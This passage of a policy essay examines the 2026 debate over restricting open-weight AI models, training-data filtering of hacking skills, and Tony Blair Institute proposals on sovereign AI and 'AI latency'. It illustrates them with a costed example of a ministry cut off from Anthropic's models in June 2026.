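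A third approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot removed cyberattack material before releasing K3.1 Pro, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Its predecessor, which was available in July, had scored 33%. The filtering therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, and K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. One advantage of filtering over training a model to refuse is that it leaves less ability to unlock. But hacking draws on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have, so there is probably a limit to how much hacking ability they can remove this way.

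Moonshot's decision also complicates McBride's account of the contest. The Chinese company gave up some performance for safety while competing hard for users, and its model still led other open-weight models in December.

### The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

Kimi K3 revived the 2024 argument in Washington, this time mainly over Chinese models. Sharma reports that the Trump administration considered putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, who feared that researchers would lose access to Chinese models. He values open-weight models because researchers can study and modify them more freely than closed ones.

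The industry answered on 24 July with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and, somewhat later, OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that people use with open models.

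The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argued that closed models can also fail or be breached, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix faults in an open model. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". The letter warns that restrictions could drive innovation overseas but does not mention China. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) nevertheless presented it as a warning that restrictions would push users towards Chinese systems, which is McBride's argument.

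Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He disputed the signatories' claim that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to settle such questions. As its accusers had pointed out, Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, but the tests he proposed would also apply to Anthropic's models.

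In August the administration told AI companies that its voluntary testing before release would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Exempting open American models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can withdraw them after release. MacCarthy points out that Meta could avoid the review for Muse Spark 1.2 because it planned to publish the weights, even though an earlier version of the model had altered another company's systems.

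The same month, Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argued, much as McBride did, that limits on American open models would not slow China and would steer the world towards Chinese ones. This is a strong argument against closing all American models. It applies less to the proposals to keep Chinese models out of the United States, which would not by themselves stop American companies from publishing weights.

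Restrictions of either kind would face legal obstacles. Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads may be unlawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted so far concerns the government's own purchases. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) observes that it is also unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment. He wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless.

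China may restrict its models before the United States does. Sharma reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of its developers' most advanced models. Such controls would leave the best freely available Chinese models further behind the frontier, and a strong American release would then add more risk than it would today. The controls would also greatly weaken McBride's warning that China will fill any gap the Americans leave, at least for the most capable models.

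## Sovereign AI and the use of AI by governments

McBride's case for American open models assumes that most countries will build on AI developed abroad. He advises those countries at TBI. Governments that worry about depending on foreign AI often want to own their AI, from the data centres to a national language model. McBride and his colleagues think most of them would gain more control by learning to use, adapt and replace systems they don't own.

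### Sovereignty as agency and choice

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), which McBride co-wrote with Hilda Barasa, PeiChin Tay, Alexander Iosad and Jakob Mökander, treats sovereignty as a matter of "agency and choice". The phrase refers to a state's ability to decide deliberately how it integrates, governs and uses AI in line with its own goals. On this definition, a country can be sovereign while renting every model it uses, provided it chose the arrangement and could change it. Owning a model gives a country little sovereignty if nobody in its ministries can put it to work.

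The authors report that the United States hosts around 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15%, and the rest of the world, mostly Europe, roughly 10%. They also report that only 32 countries have data centres built for AI. The shares come from Epoch AI and are based on where the computing capacity is located. An American company's data centre in Kenya counts as Kenyan, even though the US government has authority over the company, so other countries probably depend on the United States more than these figures suggest.

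The authors argue from this that states face a trilemma, in which none can maximise control, capability and coherence all at once. Control means domestic capacity that no foreigner can switch off. Capability means access to the best systems, which for most countries come from abroad. Coherence means that a government's regulation, industrial policy, budget and diplomacy all support the same strategy. The United Arab Emirates, for example, got secure access to American computing by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China.

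Coherence doesn't fit the trilemma very well. Control and capability compete, because money spent on a weak national model can't be spent on access to a strong foreign one. But a government can make its ministries agree without giving up either. Coherence is more like a condition for benefiting from the other two. For example, a country that subsidises a national AI company while its ministries buy only from America spends money on control without gaining it.

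The authors want governments to decide, for each layer of the AI stack, whether to control it, steer it or depend on others. Japan controls some of its computing through national supercomputers. Governments steer by shaping markets through regulation, standards or purchasing. Dependence can be active, as when India bargains for technology transfer in chipmaking, or passive, as when a government adopts a foreign system as is and can't modify or audit it. The authors illustrate the scheme with six countries, but they don't measure whether these countries ended up with better services or more bargaining power than others. They treat all six as examples of sovereignty, including Kenya's "negotiated dependence", so it is unclear what they would count as failure.

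Their seven recommendations start with securing access to frontier models, spreading AI through the economy and pooling national demand so that suppliers take a country seriously. Governments should also buy systems that work with other suppliers' products, adapt small open-weight models to local needs, train people, and plan electricity supply together with data centres. Governments need enough domestic computing power to run models for critical services, but most can leave training frontier models to others.

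The authors want multi-year contracts with AI companies that include "non-interruption clauses". These clauses have looked weaker since June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. They bind the company but not its government, so no contract could lawfully have kept the service running.

Other think tanks have reached similar positions. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies layer by layer and diversifies its suppliers. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) think middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) puts more emphasis on building AI and argues for strategies that let a country "influence, develop and deploy" it.

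### Why a government's own use comes first

A state gains nothing from an AI model until someone builds it into the work of, say, a tax office or a hospital. A country that owns an excellent model but keeps its land register on paper benefits little from the model, and may settle property disputes more slowly than a country with rented models and good registers. In his foreword to the January paper, Tony Blair calls failure to access and apply the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty.

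McBride had worked on a related problem as fourth author of *Government Resilience in the Digital Age* (Raieste, Rebane et al., 2024), which examines what a state needs to keep working through a war or a disaster. He and his co-authors, drawn from government, business and universities, imagined a crisis in which a state loses data centres, reliable electricity and eventually much of its habitable territory, then worked out what would have kept it running. They recommended digital versions of critical services, civil servants who can work remotely, better cybersecurity, backup internet connections, copies of key systems (abroad if necessary), rules for managing suppliers, and a central body to run exercises.

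Imagining a crisis is a good way to find weak points, but it doesn't test the remedies. The authors did not compare states that had taken these steps with those that hadn't. Much of their evidence comes from Estonia, which keeps copies of key registers in a "data embassy" in another country, and from Ukraine, which moved government data to friendly countries after Russia invaded in 2022.

They also observed that changing how an organisation makes decisions is usually much harder than digitising a service. If that also holds for AI, buying access to a model won't by itself make a ministry good at using it.

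The 2024 report already included a plan for losing a supplier. It accepted that governments would use foreign AI tools they couldn't fully inspect, and proposed adding each tool as a "switchable feature" that officials could turn off without the whole service failing. This works while AI is an optional addition, but it gets harder once a government follows TBI's later advice and builds AI into its core operations, because the staff who used to do the work by hand move on to other jobs. The government then needs a second model to switch to.

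Whether a government can switch suppliers depends partly on how it buys AI. The Tony Blair Institute wants contracts for major AI systems to require open interfaces, and data and models that the government can move to another cloud. The institute's *Open Source* (2026) advises governments to describe a problem and let small firms propose solutions, and to split long contracts into stages. It also warns that quotas for open-source software have tended not to work, and that a closed product is sometimes cheaper. McBride's part in the paper is unconfirmed. The press release, *Open-source AI critical for middle powers' global standing* (2026), names Guy Ward-Jackson as lead author and does not mention McBride, so the paper is better evidence of the institute's position than of McBride's.

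Redbox, a tool that the British government has retired, is the paper's most useful evidence on staff skills. The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, an in-house team of engineers, built it to analyse complex documents, but most of the demand was for secure access to an ordinary language model. Once commercial products offered that, the team moved on to other work. The project was still useful, because the engineers learned what civil servants wanted and recognised when to stop. A department without such people has to rely on its suppliers for both judgements.

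### AI latency

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (May 2026), Ward-Jackson and McBride argued that Europe should prepare for losing access to frontier AI by developing "AI latency", the capacity to deploy or build a good-enough substitute quickly. They rejected building a fully European digital stack, which they said would cost an estimated $300 billion and take a decade. They also rejected only adopting foreign AI, because that would give Europe nothing to fall back on in a crisis.

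They took the idea from nuclear strategy. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has a large civilian nuclear industry, stocks of separated plutonium and the industrial capacity to make a bomb fairly quickly. Europe would likewise keep the people, computing and data it needs to produce a capable model, but would not build a frontier model.

Waiting for all of Europe to agree would take too long, so Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest a coalition of willing countries. Each would need some national capability. France has the model developer Mistral, and Germany has the Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds the maintenance of open-source software. Britain could enlarge its Incubator. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) had proposed turning it into a national open-source laboratory.

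The plan has five elements:

- a flagship programme that repeatedly distils and fine-tunes leading open-weight models, as Singapore's SEA-LION project has done with Llama and Qwen;
- strategic datasets and shared computing on the members' own soil;
- people in Europe who understand every stage of making a model, from preparing data to safety;
- governments that buy some open-source products and routinely switch between model providers, so that officials have practised before a crisis;
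- an agreement on what triggers the emergency plan.

The call for computing at home and the 2024 report address different threats, although the call seems to contradict the report's warning that tying infrastructure to a country's territory creates new vulnerabilities. A country that fears a foreign supplier will stop serving it needs computers at home, and if it also fears invasion, it needs copies abroad as well, which adds to the cost.

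Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which allies treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Possible triggers include sudden export restrictions, diverging regulation, and the loss of a connection to a foreign model that critical sectors rely on. Under Article 5, however, each ally decides what help it considers necessary, so support is not fully automatic. Regulation also tends to diverge slowly, so members could argue for months over whether it had become a crisis.

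The nuclear comparison explains the basic idea but is misleading in other ways. AI latency needs constant spending because a model that Europe fine-tunes this year will look poor in two years, whereas plutonium keeps for decades and a proven bomb design still works. Treaty commitments and the likely alarm of its neighbours give Japan reasons not to build a bomb, while the main thing keeping Europe from the AI frontier is cost. A country that could build a bomb quickly may also deter others because they fear the weapon. Nobody fears a substitute language model, which can only make a cut-off less damaging and therefore less tempting, as an oil reserve does for an embargo. The authors' other comparison, with factories that can raise production in wartime, fits better.

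Their definition also combines two abilities that take very different amounts of time to use. A ministry that has prepared can start running a downloaded model within hours. Training a new general-purpose model takes months and requires chips that Europe must already have, because a dispute that cuts off American models could also cut off American chips. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, thinks most components of the AI stack have some alternative, but that reducing the vulnerable points may take more planning than policymakers are doing now. A Brookings paper on middle powers suggests binding, reciprocal procurement, which would give suppliers revenue they could borrow against and make the coalition harder to abandon in years without a crisis.

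### A foreign ministry in June 2026

A real interruption came a month after the essay. Late on Friday 12 June, Anthropic switched off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. The Commerce Department had banned access for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide.

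A European foreign ministry might use Fable 5 to translate cables, summarise embassy reports and draft replies to citizens stranded abroad. If this saved staff time worth €100,000 per working day, the ministry would have lost €1.2 million in savings over the 12 working days when the model was unavailable.

Under pure adoption, the ministry has built everything around Fable 5. If it needs the whole period to find, approve and test a replacement, it loses €1.2 million. It might lose much less by moving to Opus 4.8, the simplest fallback, which comes from the same supplier. But Opus would not have helped if the order had covered every Anthropic model, and the ministry could not have known that Washington's order would cover only two.

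Under full self-sufficiency, the ministry runs a European model on European servers, which probably still use foreign chips. The ministry is unaffected on 12 June, but if its model is 80% as useful as Fable 5, it gives up €20,000 every working day, or about €5 million a year, on top of the cost of building the model.

Under latency, the ministry normally uses Fable 5 but keeps an open-weight model on a government server and has practised switching to it. Suppose that model is also 80% as useful. The ministry loses all of the savings for one day during the changeover and a fifth of them on each of the other eleven days, a total of €320,000. The fallback saves €880,000 compared with the worst case under pure adoption, so it is worth having if it costs less than that for each interruption of this kind. These figures are invented, and staff time is a poor measure of the harm done to someone left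 stranded. But self-sufficiency would be the most expensive option here unless interruptions were long or very frequent.

The coalition's emergency plan would have made little difference. Governments could easily have spent those weeks deciding whether a crisis had begun, and nobody could have trained a new general-purpose model in time. The ministry needed an approved second model, past tasks to test it on, and staff who had already used it.

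The ministry would also have had to test Fable 5 again when it became available again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, and another country's diplomats would want to know what that had changed.

A future order could be harder on foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this one an escalation and told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality in June, American customers could have kept both models, and there might have been less pressure to end the restrictions.

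### Objections

A substitute model can be good enough for translating cables but too weak to defend a ministry's network. How good a security model has to be depends on what the attackers have. Open models trail the best closed ones, so a ministry that fell back on an open model could face attackers with a better one. Ward-Jackson and McBride do not address this. Latency still leaves the ministry better off than having no model, but it needs a separate standard of "good enough" for each task. For security work, the ministry should arrange several closed suppliers before it relies on an open model.

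Other critics suspect that "agency" is a flattering word for dependence. In a policy brief, the University of Cambridge (2025) warned that Britain's investment strategy risked creating "managed dependence" instead of lasting sovereignty. McBride and his co-authors use the same phrase for something governments should do well. The Bennett School (2025) argued that a government has not acquired sovereignty if it can't audit the algorithms that manage its energy grids or contest the terms that govern its health data.

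TBI recommends audit rights too, so the disagreement is largely about whether a dependent government has the power to insist on them, which a small country often lacks. Latency makes agency easier to test, because a government can measure how many days it needs to replace a model and how much worse the replacement is. A government that has never tried to replace a model has little basis for claiming that it could leave its supplier.

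Some technology companies with links to this work may gain when governments adopt more AI. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* thanks employees of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for their advice, and TBI's largest known donor co-founded Oracle. Oxford's research archive lists Nortal, a technology company that works for governments, as the publisher of *Government resilience in the digital age*. The first author, Andres Raieste, is a senior vice president at Nortal. The report recommends making critical public services cloud-compatible, which is a kind of work that technology contractors sell.

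None of this shows that a company shaped a conclusion. Some of the advice would cost vendors money, since portable data and switching rights make it easier for customers to leave. The claim that most deserves suspicion is that for many countries wide adoption will bring "far greater returns" than joining the race to train frontier models. TBI supports it mainly with the cost of training and doesn't measure the gains from adoption.

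### American influence and the freedom to leave

In 2024 McBride wanted the United States to lead in open models because that would give it influence over countries that build on them. In 2026 he wants Europe to be able to do without any particular supplier. The Tony Blair Institute describes American and Chinese open models as rival attempts to bind middle powers to one country's technology, including the clouds and chips that a model runs best on. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa. If Europe avoids this dependence, as McBride advises, the United States gains less from leading in open models.

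The best way to reconcile the two is to distinguish the influence a supplier has because customers keep choosing it from the power it has because they can't leave. Latency removes that power but lets a good supplier keep its customers. McBride's advice to Washington still makes sense if the aim is to stop China from locking other countries in and if American developers are willing to compete for users with every release.

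The June withdrawal strengthens this reading. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so an American open model protects a foreign ministry from a cut-off better than an American closed one does. Washington would also rather see the ministry use an American open model than a Chinese one. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national model. Its acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes in the foreword to *Open Source* that the country did so because sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer".

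But America could then lose its influence as soon as a better model appeared, and McBride's 2024 essays promised much more than that. This reconciliation also works only for model weights. In 2025 McBride and Thierer wanted Washington to promote American technology more broadly abroad, and a country that has built its public services on American chips and cloud services can't replace them quickly. In that case, the more influence America has, the less free the buyer is to leave, a conflict the latency essay does not address.
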